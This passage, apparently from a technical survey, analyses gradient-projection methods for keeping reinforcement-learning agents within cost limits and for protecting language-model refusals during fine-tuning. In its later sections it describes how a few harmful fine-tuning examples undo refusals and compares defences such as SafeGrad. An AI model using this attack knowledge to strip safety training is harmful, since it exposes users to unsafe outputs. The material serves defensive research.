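Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long each method stayed over the cost limit after crossing it. CUP averaged between 6 and 38 epochs, depending on the task, and CSPO averaged between 2 and 8. An epoch was 20,000 steps, so on its slowest task CUP averaged about 770,000 steps over the limit. CUP also recovered more slowly than PPO with a simple adjustable penalty on seven of the nine tasks. On the Humanoid task, however, CUP had fewer violations than CSPO, 36 against 101.

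CUP's settings may partly explain its slow recovery. Belouadah and colleagues used a multiplier step size of 0.01 for CUP, but 0.035 for CSPO and for PPO with a penalty. They also chose CSPO's recovery strength separately for walking and navigation tasks. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that CUP keeps an agent within its cost limit throughout training, even on the task it is practising.

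### Adding an old limit

None of these experiments included a retained cost. PCPO and CUP, like CPO, use only the current task's episodes, so their projection can satisfy the button's cost limit and still produce a policy that tips the mug at the faucet. Preventing this requires a second constraint with its own limit, current cost and cost advantages. The averages in that constraint must be taken over the states the arm visits at the faucet, so the arm has to go back there regularly. Training also requires a critic that predicts faucet costs and, in CUP, a second multiplier.

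A developer could instead store faucet episodes from the end of the old training and measure every later policy against the old one. CPO's theory allows this, but the error grows with the KL divergence from the old policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, even a divergence of 0.0001 adds as much as 14 to the possible cost. If the old policy is close to its cost limit, a strict guarantee would therefore allow almost no learning.

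The slack is also hard to estimate. The agent in the earlier example averages 20 under a limit of 25 because one episode in ten costs 200. An average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 13, far more than the true slack of 5. There is a 12 per cent chance that those episodes contain no accident, in which case the agent appears to have 25 units of slack and the projection may let through a step that breaks the limit. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take 3,600 episodes on the old task before each update.

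Even an accurate projection would let the old cost rise to its limit whenever that helps the new reward. CUP's costs in the 2022 experiments ended within 5 per cent of their limits. The first new task could therefore use up all the slack before the next one starts. A developer who wants to keep some slack would have to set the old limit below the true one.

### When the limits cannot all be met

PCPO handles several limits by projecting onto each in turn, and FOCOPS gives each cost its own multiplier. Both need a policy that meets every limit. Suppose an old cost has s₁ = (−1, 1), a new cost has s₂ = (1, −1), and both are 0.1 above their limits. Any small step that lowers one cost raises the other. Starting from (0.4, 0), projecting onto the old limit gives (0.15, 0.25), and projecting onto the new one then gives (0.25, 0.15). Further projections alternate between these two steps forever,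 so the result depends on which limit comes last. In FOCOPS, both multipliers ν keep rising while both costs exceed their limits, until the reward hardly affects training.

The theory behind these methods mostly assumes that this problem does not arise. Belouadah and colleagues assume that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. The CUP paper claims that its projection always satisfies a similar condition because the surrogate cost of the current policy is zero. But by the paper's definition, that surrogate equals the current policy's actual cost. If the agent is over its limit, the current policy does not show that a safe one exists.

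When the costs come from separate tasks, the limits may be compatible even if training reaches a local deadlock. If the agent can tell the faucet from the button, and can meet each limit when trained on that task alone, a large enough network could meet both. The deadlock then comes from the shared weights near the current policy, and training from a different starting point or giving each task some weights of its own could remove it. If the agent cannot tell the tasks apart, or the network is too small, no projection will help, and the developer must decide which limit takes priority or relax one of them.

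## PCRPO: reward and cost gradients inside one safe-learning algorithm

PCRPO (projection constraint-rectified policy optimization) uses both the cost limit, as PCPO and CUP do, and the angle between the gradients, as PCGrad does. Gu, Sel and colleagues proposed it in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) for an agent whose reward and cost belong to the same task. They started from CRPO, a 2021 method that trains only on the reward while the cost is within its limit and only on the cost otherwise. Near the limit, CRPO keeps switching between the two, and if the gradients conflict, each kind of step partly undoes the other.

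### Three regimes and the band between them

PCRPO places a band around the limit b, running from b + h⁻ to b + h⁺. Gu and colleagues call h⁻ (zero or negative) and h⁺ (zero or positive) slack values, but these are settings chosen by the developer, not the distance between the present cost and the limit. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the present cost C and picks one of three regimes:

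- If C is above the band, the update is s, which only aims to lower the cost.
- If C is inside the band, the update combines r and s.
- If C is below the band, the update is r, which only aims to raise the reward.

The combined update depends on the angle between r and s. Above 90 degrees, it is the average of the two projected gradients:

v = ½(r⁺ + s⁺), where r⁺ = r − (r · s / s · s) s and s⁺ = s − (r · s / r · r) r.

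At 90 degrees or less, it is the plain average, v = ½(r + s).

In the two-weight example, r = (4, 0) and s = (−1, 1), the limit is 25, and the band runs from 20 to 30. The table shows first-order changes for a step of 0.1.

| Present cost | Update | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (4, 0) | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| 24 | (1, 1.5) | +0.4 | −0.05 |
| 32 | (−1, 1) | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The combined update lowers the cost to first order unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. So if the gradients stay the same, the agent hovers around 20, the lower edge of the band, rather than around its limit. At that level, one reward step and eight combined steps leave the cost unchanged and raise the reward by 4.8, or 0.53 per step. CRPO would hover around 25 and need two cost steps for every reward step, which would raise the reward by 0.27 per step.

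The developer can also remove one of the regimes. With h⁺ infinite and h⁻ zero, the agent never trains on the cost alone. With h⁺ zero and h⁻ infinitely negative, it never trains on the reward alone, and it keeps lowering the cost however far below the limit it already is. (Gu and colleagues' main text swaps these two cases, but their pseudocode has them as described here.)

### A longer update is not a safer one

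Gu and colleagues justify the two formulas by comparing the lengths of the updates, preferring the longer one in each case. They argue that when the gradients conflict, the projected average is longer than the plain average, so less of the two gradients cancels out. When the gradients agree, the plain average is longer.

An update's length does not show whether it is safe. In the example, the projected average (1, 1.5) has length 1.80 and the plain average (1.5, 0.5) has length 1.58, but the projected average is safer because its inner product with s is positive. Doubling the plain average would make it longer than the projected one, but it would also raise the cost twice as fast.

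The inequality can also fail when the gradients conflict sharply. With s = (−1, 0.1), the plain average has length 1.5 and the projected average has length 0.25, yet only the shorter update lowers the cost. The proof shows that projection adds a positive multiple of each gradient, but when the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, adding more of both can shorten their sum.

Gu and colleagues make a similar argument for preferring PCRPO to PCGrad, stating that PCRPO's update is longer. They describe PCGrad's update as ½(r + s⁺), in which only the cost gradient loses its opposing part. In the example, that update is (2, 0.5), with a length of 2.06, which makes it longer than PCRPO's. Choosing the longer update would be harmful here, because a step of 0.1 along it raises the cost by 0.15, while PCRPO's lowers it by 0.05.

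PCGrad, as Yu and colleagues published it, differs from that rival. It removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, which gives (2, 3), twice PCRPO's (1, 1.5). When the gradients agree, PCGrad adds them unchanged, which again gives twice PCRPO's update. With one reward and one cost, PCRPO's two formulas therefore give half of PCGrad's update. PCRPO's new part is the band that determines when to use them.

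Gu and colleagues also claim that PCRPO improves performance at every step and converges to the best performance. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that the proof covers only the sum of the two objectives, so the cost could rise while the sum improves. The proof also covers only combined updates. In the cost-only regime of the example, the reward falls by 0.4 and the cost by 0.2, so the sum gets worse. Fan and colleagues say that PCRPO converges to a point that meets the standard optimality conditions for a constrained problem, but Gu and colleagues do not prove this.

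The practical algorithm also departs from the analysis by projecting the natural gradients F⁻¹r and F⁻¹s, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Making an update perpendicular to F⁻¹s does not make it perpendicular to s. Suppose r = (16, 0), s = (−1, 1) and F is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The natural gradients are (4, 0) and (−0.25, 1), which conflict, and PCRPO's formula turns them into about (1.88, 0.97). The inner product of this update with s is −0.91, so the cost rises. Measuring angles with F, as PCPO does in its KL version, would avoid the problem.

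### The 2024 experiments

Gu and colleagues built a set of simulated robot tasks, Safety-MuJoCo, and compared PCRPO with CRPO on two of them. A two-legged walker earned reward for speed, and a humanoid earned it for standing up. The walker's cost was the sum of its squared motor commands, and the humanoid's cost also included forces on its body, so both measured effort and strain more than accidents. The researchers left the cost out of training for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration. PCRPO achieved better reward and cost than CRPO on both tasks.

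They also used Omnisafe, a library of safe-learning algorithms, to compare PCRPO with PCPO, CUP and PPO with an adjustable penalty. The robots incurred a cost of 1 for every step above a speed threshold, and each run lasted 10 million steps. On the one-legged Hopper, PCRPO had the highest reward and stayed within the cost limit, which CUP and penalised PPO struggled to meet. On the four-legged Ant, PCRPO and PCPO both met the limit, and PCRPO had the higher reward.

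In the comparison, PCRPO had some room for tuning that the other methods lacked. Its band was ±0.25 around a limit of 0.5 on Ant, but ran from 16 to 25 on Hopper, where the limit was 25. PCRPO and PCPO also used a learning rate more than three times that of CUP and penalised PPO. Gu and colleagues took the baseline settings from Omnisafe's tuning, and PCRPO still led when they gave every method the higher rate.

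One of two ablations compared four versions of the band on the walker, with a cost limit of 40. All four balanced reward and cost better than CRPO. With a fixed band of ±20, the cost settled at the band's edge. When the band shrank to zero during training, the cost settled at the limit and the reward stayed good, so a shrinking band uses the full cost budget. The version with infinite h⁺ also allowed five times as much KL divergence in its combined updates as the others, so its results do not isolate the band's effect.

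The second ablation, on the humanoid, replaced PCRPO's projection with what Gu and colleagues call PCGrad's algorithm. PCRPO did better on both reward and cost. If their code matches their description of PCGrad, this is evidence for projecting both gradients instead of only the cost gradient. The result doesn't favor PCRPO's projection over the original PCGrad's, because both give the same update direction.

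### How often reward and cost conflict

Projection only matters if the gradients conflict. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, published in March 2026, is one of the few papers to measure how often they do. With its method, COX-Q, the gradients conflicted in fewer than 10 per cent of cases during the first 200,000 steps of training on five navigation tasks. In one of these tasks, where a robot pushes an object to a goal, the figure was below 2 per cent.

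These conflicts concern the robot's actions rather than the network's weights. When COX-Q chooses an exploratory action, it calculates how changing that action would affect the predicted reward and the predicted cost in the robot's current situation. An action in these tasks is only two numbers, such as the forces on the left and right wheels.

A new reward and a retained cost can conflict in a network's shared weights even when they do not conflict over any action. Suppose one shared weight controls how fast an arm reaches, both at the button and at the faucet. Reaching faster at the button raises the new reward without affecting any cost, while reaching faster at the faucet raises the risk to the mug without affecting the new reward. Raising the shared weight therefore raises both the reward and the cost. Most conflict with a retained cost is of this kind because the new reward and the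 old cost arise in different situations, so a measurement in action space would miss most of it.

COX-Q also covers only situations where the predicted cost is over the limit, and it counts a conflict only if a weighted sum of the two gradients would make one objective worse. With r = (1.5, 0), s = (−1, 1) and equal weights, the sum is (0.5, 1), which improves both objectives, so COX-Q would record no conflict even though the cosine is −0.71. The 10 per cent figure is therefore not the share of updates with a negative r · s.

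The researchers offer two explanations for the low figure. The first is that both objectives ranged from about 0 to 30, whereas conflicts often arise when one has a much larger scale than the other. This fits how they count conflicts, since a weighted sum harms an objective only when the other dominates it. The second is that rewards and costs were both sparse, so most gradients were close to zero and largely random. COX-Q also underestimated costs early in training, and may have missed conflicts in situations it wrongly predicted to be safe.

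Conflict probably matters more in other tasks. In a driving simulator, the researchers set the cost limit at 0.01 so that the car would nearly always be over it, which increased the number of conflicts. They compared COX-Q with ORAC, a similar method whose exploration does not resolve conflicts. At an intersection, COX-Q had 1,123 collisions and other unsafe events during training, compared with 3,589 for ORAC. In the overtaking task, the two trained cars crashed about equally often in 2,000 tests (99 and 97 times), but ORAC's car ran out of time in 887 tests and COX-Q's in none. Each method had only one training run per scenario, so the smaller differences could be chance. The researchers did not report a conflict rate for driving.

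### Three later ways to combine the gradients

PCRPO gives its projected gradients equal weight everywhere inside the band. In KFCPO, introduced by Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, the weights change smoothly with the cost:

w_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(C − m))) and w_r = 1 − w_c.

Here m is a point below the limit, and k sets how quickly the emphasis shifts from reward to cost. If the gradients conflict, the update is w_r r + w_c s⁺. KFCPO removes the conflicting part from only the cost gradient, so with equal weights it produces the same (2, 0.5) update that Gu and colleagues rejected.

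Lim and Yoo accept that such an update can raise the cost, and rely on w_c to make this safe. In the example, the cost stops rising once w_c reaches 0.8, which happens at a cost of 21.4 when m = 20 and k = 1. If the conflict were sharper, with a cosine of −0.995 and the same gradient lengths, the cost would rise until it reached 25.6, just over a limit of 25. The shift in weights therefore can't guarantee that the cost stays within the limit without some bound on the conflict.

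On two navigation tasks where a robot had to reach a goal, KFCPO earned 50.2 and 10.3 per cent more reward than the best other method that met the limit. On two harder tasks with buttons to press, only KFCPO consistently met the limit, but all methods earned little reward. These averages come from three seeds, and the comparison did not include PCRPO. KFCPO also approximates the Fisher matrix layer by layer and cancels updates that change the policy too much. The experiments do not separate the effects of these features from the effect of the weights.

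Boundary-seeking policy gradient (BSPG), which Fan and colleagues published in August 2026, removes the part of r along s at every angle, so that this part of the update leaves the cost unchanged to first order. It then adds a second part that moves the cost towards its limit from either side:

v = r − (r · s / s · s) s + η (C − b) s / ‖s‖,

where η sets the strength of the pull. When C is above the limit b, the last term lowers the cost. When C is below it, the last term raises the cost, in order to turn unused slack into reward.

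That works only if reward and cost conflict. Suppose r is (−4, 0), which agrees with s, the cost is 15, the limit is 25 and η is 1. A step of 0.1 then raises the cost by 1.4 and lowers the reward by 2.0. The practical version caps the pull, which would reduce this effect. Fan and colleagues' argument for staying at the limit assumes that every policy with the highest reward exceeds the limit, which may not hold for a retained cost. A new task might reward the same caution as the old one, and BSPG would still push the old cost up to its limit.

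Fan and colleagues tested BSPG on a single navigation task. It earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO (another method based on gradient angles). BSPG kept its cost near the limit, while the other two stayed well below the limit.

The third method, cone-constrained policy optimization (CCPO), from November 2026, projects both gradients as PCRPO does but changes their weights:

v = (‖s‖ r⁺ + ‖r‖ s⁺) / (‖r‖ + ‖s‖).

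Both parts then have the same length, so the direction of the update does not depend on the units of the cost, whereas the directions of PCRPO's and PCGrad's updates do.

The table compares the methods on the two-weight example, again with a step of 0.1. In the boundary-seeking row, the cost is 0.4 below its limit and η is 1.

| Method | Update | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
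| PCRPO, inside the band | (1, 1.5) | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| KFCPO, w_c = 0.5 | (2, 0.5) | +0.80 | +0.15 |
| KFCPO, w_c = 0.9 | (0.4, 0.9) | +0.16 | −0.05 |
| BSPG | (2.28, 1.72) | +0.91 | +0.06 |
| CCPO | (0.52, 1.26) | +0.21 | −0.07 |

Hao and colleagues prove a stronger result for CCPO than Gu and colleagues do for PCRPO. If the reward gradient changes at a rate of at most L₁ and the risk gradient at a rate of at most L₂, any step size below both 1/(2L₁) and 1/(2L₂) improves both objectives. This guarantee covers finite steps and every conflicting angle except exact opposition, but it requires exact gradients. When the two directions are almost exactly opposed, CCPO drops the reward and follows s alone.

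In CCPO, s is the gradient of a learned risk score rather than of an average cost. A separate network learns this score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects how soon and how badly the agent is likely to break its constraints. Training lowers the score. Because the score has no upper limit set as a constraint, CCPO has no measure of slack and keeps lowering risk even when it is already low.

Hao and colleagues tested CCPO on four simulated navigation tasks with five seeds each. The table shows the average percentage of violations, then the average reward, late in training.

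| Robot | CCPO | PCRPO | CUP | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 4.9; 23.7 | 42.8; 22.0 | 41.1; 21.0 | 50.2; 22.4 |
| Car | 0.5; 28.6 | 11.9; 24.9 | 16.5; −1.4 | 46.9; 12.7 |
| Doggo | 0.3; 25.1 | 16.8; 8.8 | 2.1; 17.5 | 4.8; 25.7 |
| Racecar | 4.5; 13.9 | 6.6; 15.2 | 15.2; 4.0 | 26.1; 17.7 |

CCPO had far fewer violations and more reward than PCRPO on three of the four robots. Measuring violations favours CCPO, though, because PCRPO, CUP and CPO aim to keep average cost below a limit, which allows some violations. CCPO also differs from PCRPO in both its risk score and its weights, so the table does not show which caused the improvement. PCRPO did not fully repeat its 2024 lead over CUP. It had more violations than CUP on two robots, by a wide margin on Doggo.

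### Conflicts between several costs

When an agent has several limits, the costs themselves can conflict. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should avoid collisions, stay in its lane and keep above a minimum speed. Avoiding collisions and staying in the lane may require nearly the same update, while keeping up speed may require the opposite one.

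Their method, GradS, goes through the cost gradients in random order. It skips any gradient whose cosine with one already kept is very high (redundant) or very low (conflicting). It then picks one of the kept gradients at random and scales it by the share of gradients kept. A Lagrangian method uses the result in place of the full sum of costs.

In the A-GEM example, the two old costs have s₁ = (−1, 1) and s₂ = (3, 0), with a cosine of −0.71. If GradS treats this as a conflict, it keeps whichever cost comes first and ignores the other for that update. A step along (1, 2) would lower both costs, but GradS does not search for such a compromise. Each cost is used at some point over many updates, but it may rise during the updates that ignore it.

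Yao and colleagues tested GradS on robots that had to follow a circle without crossing a boundary or going too fast or too slowly. The table shows averages over four learning algorithms for two of the robots. The cost is for the most violated constraint, scaled so that the limit is 1.

| Treatment of the costs | Ball: reward; cost | Car: reward; cost |
|---|---|---|
| GradS | 293; 0.77 | 197; 0.72 |
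| All costs together | 164; 1.68 | 22; 2.94 |
| One cost at random | 504; 2.92 | 213; 1.44 |
| Most violated cost only | 99; 1.81 | 5; 2.73 |

Only GradS met the limits on average. Picking a cost at random without first removing any gradients earned more reward but exceeded the limits. Yao and colleagues suggest that random choice helps the agent explore and escape poor solutions, while removing redundant costs keeps one type of cost from dominating the others. GradS does not address conflict between reward and cost, and its convergence bound weakens with every cost it drops.

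### None of these studies changed the task

The experiments with PCRPO, COX-Q, KFCPO, BSPG, CCPO and GradS all trained an agent on one task, with the same reward and costs throughout. They show how well an agent can learn to stay within a cost limit while training on the task the limit applies to. None tested whether the agent still stays within that limit when it later learns another task.

A developer could use PCRPO for a retained cost by taking both s and C from fresh episodes on the old task, but noise in C could then put PCRPO in the wrong regime. The earlier agent's cost averages 20 because one episode in ten costs 200. If the band runs from 20 to 30 and C is estimated from 20 episodes, the estimate has a 39 per cent chance of falling below the band. PCRPO would then train on the new reward alone, without protecting the old limit. The estimate also has a 13 per cent chance of landing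 above the band, which would stop training on the new task for that update. A wider band would reduce these errors, but it would also leave more of the cost budget unused or let the cost rise further above the limit before PCRPO gives it full priority.

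## Gradient surgery in language models trained on new tasks

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and further training on another task can undo those refusals. A language model is also a policy, whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of one. The natural retained cost is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Estimating the gradient of that rate would require sampling and judging many answers at every update, so researchers use a simpler loss. They collect safety examples, usually harmful requests paired with refusals, and the loss falls as those refusals become more probable. The old-cost direction s is minus the gradient of this loss.

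This makes s much easier to measure than it is for a robot. A stored request and its refusal stay valid however much the weights change, so the developer can compute s on a fresh batch at any time. But these methods usually set no limit on the safety loss, so there is no slack to measure. *SPARD* (2026) is an exception. Its algorithm takes a step on the new task, then projects the weights back if the safety loss exceeds a threshold, in the same order as PCPO. Even so, a threshold on the loss is not a limit on the attack success rate, because a model can become less likely to use the stored wording and still refuse.

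### SafeGrad trims the new task's gradient

Companies that host language models often let customers fine-tune them on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can remove the refusals. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, proposed a defence for the host. At each step it computes r from the customer's data and s from a small set of safety examples. If the two conflict, it applies GEM's one-sided projection to r. It then adds s with a weight ρ, normally 1:

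v = r⁺ + ρs, where r⁺ is r after the projection.

In the two-weight example this gives (1, 3), which lowers the safety loss instead of only holding it steady, as GEM's (2, 2) does.

SafeGrad also uses a different safety loss. The ordinary loss only measures how probable the model finds the tokens of one stored refusal. Yi and colleagues instead keep a frozen copy of the original model, with weights θ₀, and penalise the distance between the two models' predictions on the safety examples:

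L(θ) = average over safety examples x of KL(P_θ₀(· | x), P_θ(· | x)).

This compares the probabilities of every possible next token, so each example carries much more information. Like elastic weight consolidation, it preserves the original model's behaviour, including any harmful answers that model already gave.

For their main tests, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 examples. Most were sentences to classify as positive or negative, and the rest were harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave the model 1,000 other harmful requests and used a second model to flag unsafe answers. The harmful score is the percentage of answers flagged, which is similar to the attack success rate.

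The cosine between r and s was 0.02 when none of the customer's examples were harmful. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter were harmful, −0.09 when half were, −0.13 when three quarters were and −0.16 when all were. The next table compares SafeGrad with plain fine-tuning and three other defences.

| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Task accuracy, 25% harmful data |
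|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 94.0 |
| SafeInstr (mixes safety examples into the data) | 3.1 | 37.5 | 94.3 |
| Lisa (alternates between customer and safety data) | 13.1 | 44.5 | 94.3 |
| PTST (adds a safety instruction only after training) | 3.7 | 19.7 | 93.5 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 93.9 |

SafeGrad pulls ahead only as the share of harmful data grows. At 5 per cent, mixing in safety examples worked equally well. Results were similar on two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where SafeGrad's average harmful scores were 2.9 and 5.8.

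These cosines are small. A cosine of −0.05 is an angle of 93 degrees, at which the projection removes only 0.25 per cent of the first-order progress on the new task, so the small change in accuracy is expected. It is unclear why such a slight conflict did so much damage. If the cosine falls steadily as the harmful share rises, it was close to zero at 5 per cent, yet plain fine-tuning at that share produced a harmful score of 34.9.

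The lengths of the gradients may explain part of this. At a cosine of −0.05, the unprojected sum r + s raises the safety loss only if r is more than 20 times as long as s. Yi and colleagues do not report the lengths, but with the KL loss such a ratio is certain to occur early in training. The two models are identical at the first step, so the KL loss and its gradient are both zero and the update is r alone. As the model drifts, s slowly grows. With a weighted sum, the drift continues until s is long enough to balance r. The projection depends only on the direction of s, so it blocks movement against s even when s is very short.

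*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) reports a related gradient score that was negative, indicating conflict, on harmless mathematics problems as well as on harmful examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can remove refusals even when the examples are chosen for low conflict. The cosine of 0.02 therefore doesn't show that an ordinary customer's data is safe.

### The projection and the KL loss

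SafeGrad combines safety examples in every update, the projection and the KL loss. Yi and colleagues' closest comparison uses 20 per cent harmful data.

| Treatment | Harmful score | Computing cost (GPU memory × hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.1 | 7.3 |
| SafeInstr | 32.7 | not reported |
| Projection with the ordinary safety loss | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| Projection with the KL loss | 4.4 | 27.7 |

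When the results are read from top to bottom, the KL loss accounts for only the last drop in the harmful score, from 11.7 to 4.4. Those runs used 100 safety examples, and the choice of loss matters more when there are fewer. With only 10 examples, and 10 per cent of the customer's data harmful, the harmful score was 31.5 with the ordinary loss and 4.6 with the KL loss, although both runs used the projection. The KL loss needed about 20 examples to reach its best level, and the ordinary loss needed at least 100 to come close to that level.

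The effect of projection itself is harder to measure. SafeInstr uses the ordinary loss without projection, but projection may not account for the whole fall from 32.7 to 11.7, because the two methods also weight the safety data differently. SafeInstr adds 100 safety examples to 1,000 others, which gives them about a tenth of the weight of the customer's data. SafeGrad computes s separately and gives it a weight of 1, and some of the 21-point fall may come from this tenfold increase. Separating the two effects would take a run that adds r and s with equal weight and never projects, which Yi and colleagues did not report with either loss.

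In their test, raising ρ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score from 4.4 to 3.4 and accuracy from 93.9 to 92.8. Projecting r amounts to giving s extra weight, which makes little difference when ρ is already 100 unless r is thousands of times longer than s. A heavily weighted KL loss might therefore protect the refusals almost as well without projection, though accuracy would drop by about one point. The main benefit of projection would then be that the developer doesn't have to choose a weight.

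Yi and colleagues show that the cosine is exactly zero after projection, but their optimiser, a variant of Adam, can bring back some of the conflict, as Adam can with PCGrad.

### Trimming the safety gradient instead

Developers can also face the opposite problem, where a capable model loses some of its other abilities when they later train it for safety. Two methods from 2026 address this by trimming s to protect r, which here is the direction that improves those abilities.

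*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). The method computes gradients on small sets of general data. The main experiments use one set for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. OGPSA then projects the safety gradient s orthogonally to these gradients, so that the update has no component along any of them. Because the general-data gradients change as the weights change, OGPSA recomputes them every few steps.

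*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on safety and reasoning problems together. The method trims s only when s opposes r, then adds all of r, multiplied by a chosen weight.

The two-weight example shows how much depends on which gradient a method trims. The table assumes equal weights and a step of 0.1.

| Method | Gradient it trims | Update | Change in ability | Change in safety loss |
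|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | r, when opposed | (1, 3) | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| PCGrad | both, when opposed | (2, 3) | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| OGPSA | s, always | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.1 |
| SAVeR² | s, when opposed | (4, 1) | +1.6 | +0.3 |

Projection gives priority to the objective whose gradient it leaves unchanged. SafeGrad and SAVeR² use the same projection formula but swap which gradient is projected. In this example, SafeGrad's update lowers the safety loss, while SAVeR²'s raises it by more than the +0.2 from the plain sum (3, 1). SAVeR² removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning, but the reasoning gradient can still oppose safety. Sun, Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by scoring each reasoning problem for conflict with s and keeping those that conflict least.

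OGPSA differs from SAVeR² when the objectives agree, because orthogonal projection removes helpful movement too. If s were (1, 1), OGPSA would still reduce it to (0, 1), while SAVeR² would leave it unchanged.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) randomly chooses whether to trim the customer's gradient or the safety gradient at each conflict, so neither has fixed priority. With equal weights in the example, each update would be either (1, 3) or (4, 1). Their average still raises the safety loss slightly, by 0.05 per step, so random choice is not neutral when one gradient is much longer than the other.

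#### What the two methods preserved

Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested OGPSA on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each model on safety data with supervised fine-tuning, with direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and with the two in sequence. With supervised fine-tuning on Qwen, the score for following instructions fell from 64.3 to 63.0 under OGPSA and to 57.3 under ordinary training. The OGPSA model was somewhat less safe, scoring 87.4 on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, compared with 90.5 for ordinary training. With DPO, OGPSA scored higher than ordinary training on both instruction following and safety.

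OGPSA's headline average depends heavily on one benchmark. In the two-stage training on Qwen, OGPSA raised the average gain over the original model from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent. That average combines relative changes on ten benchmarks, so small changes count heavily on a test of short factual questions where the original model scored only 3.3 per cent. OGPSA raised the score after training on that test from 0.5 to 3.0 per cent, which accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained. On Llama, the same benchmark accounts for more than the entire improvement.

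In ablations, Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that when they computed the protected directions once and never updated them, factual accuracy after DPO was 1.5 per cent, no better than without OGPSA. Updating the directions every five steps raised it to 3.4 per cent. Accuracy also depended on the reference data. It was 1.9 per cent with only helpfulness data and 3.2 per cent with only truthfulness data. A projection protects what its reference data covers, and the same presumably holds for SafeGrad, where safety examples about weapons might do little to protect refusals about fraud.

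SAVeR² raised the average safety score of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 44.0 to 92.8. Sun, Liu and colleagues say the projection effectively eliminates the loss of reasoning ability, and they prove that, with exact gradients, any loss is of second order in the step size. Their mathematics results fit this, with 93.1 per cent correct compared with 92.8 before safety training, but the model's score on a coding benchmark fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

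Without the reasoning-preserving step, the model scored 90.6 on mathematics and 32.5 on code. The step raised these scores by 2.5 and 1.2 points. Although the step trims the safety gradient, safety scores were slightly higher with it, and the score on a benchmark that also judges the written reasoning rose from 68.7 to 78.0. The two-weight example shows that trimming can harm safety, depending on the lengths and angles of the gradients, but that harm did not appear in these results.

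### Task gradients under reinforcement learning

SafeGrad applies its projection during supervised training, where the model learns to copy given answers. Models also learn new tasks by reinforcement learning, where the gradients may interfere less to begin with. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on mathematics, science, logic and coding. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

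| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, all tasks mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised, one task after another | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, one task after another | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

They also trained a separate copy of the model on each task and compared the weight changes. Under supervised training, the cosines between different tasks' changes ranged from about 0.1 to 1 in absolute value, and some pairs, such as mathematics and code, moved the weights in opposite directions. Under reinforcement learning, the average cosine was around 0.00001, and the changes were over 200 times smaller in norm than under supervised training.

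#### Why the inner products are smaller

Zhu and colleagues' explanation rests on how the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), computes its gradient. For each problem x, the model writes a group of G answers. An answer's advantage Âₖ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Let Sₖ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer k. Then

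g = (1/G) Σ Âₖ Sₖ.

The advantages in a group add up to zero. Subtracting the group's average gradient S̄ from every Sₖ therefore changes nothing:

g = (1/G) Σ Âₖ (Sₖ − S̄).

Whatever all the answers have in common cancels out, leaving only their differences. Let V² be an upper bound on the average squared length of these differences for a task. Since the average squared advantage is 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the magnitude of the expected inner product of the gradients for tasks i and j to VᵢVⱼ. Supervised training has no such cancellation because its gradient is the full S for a given answer. The corresponding limit is MᵢMⱼ, where M² bounds the average squared length of S.

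The measured length of S was about 7.1 in supervised training, because the model often assigned low probability to the given answers. In reinforcement learning, where the model generated its own answers, the length of S was about 0.1 and the differences were about 0.01.

This explains why the inner products are small, but not why the gradients would be orthogonal. Suppose a problem from task A has two answers with S₁ = (5, 1) and S₂ = (5, −1), and only the first is correct. The advantages are 1 and −1, so g = ½[(5, 1) − (5, −1)] = (0, 1). Suppose a problem from task B has the same S₁ and S₂, but only the second answer is correct, so g = (0, −1). Supervised training on the two correct answers would give gradients that mostly agree, with an inner product of 24. The inner product of the two values of g is −1, which is much smaller in magnitude, but their cosine is also −1, the worst possible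 conflict.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that independent vectors with a mean of zero are nearly perpendicular in millions of dimensions. That is true of the noise in the two gradients. But the useful part of a policy gradient is its average, which is not zero, and there is no reason to expect the averages to be unrelated when two tasks share weights. Noise also pushes the measured cosine between the gradients towards zero, just as irrelevant weights weakened GEM's projection.

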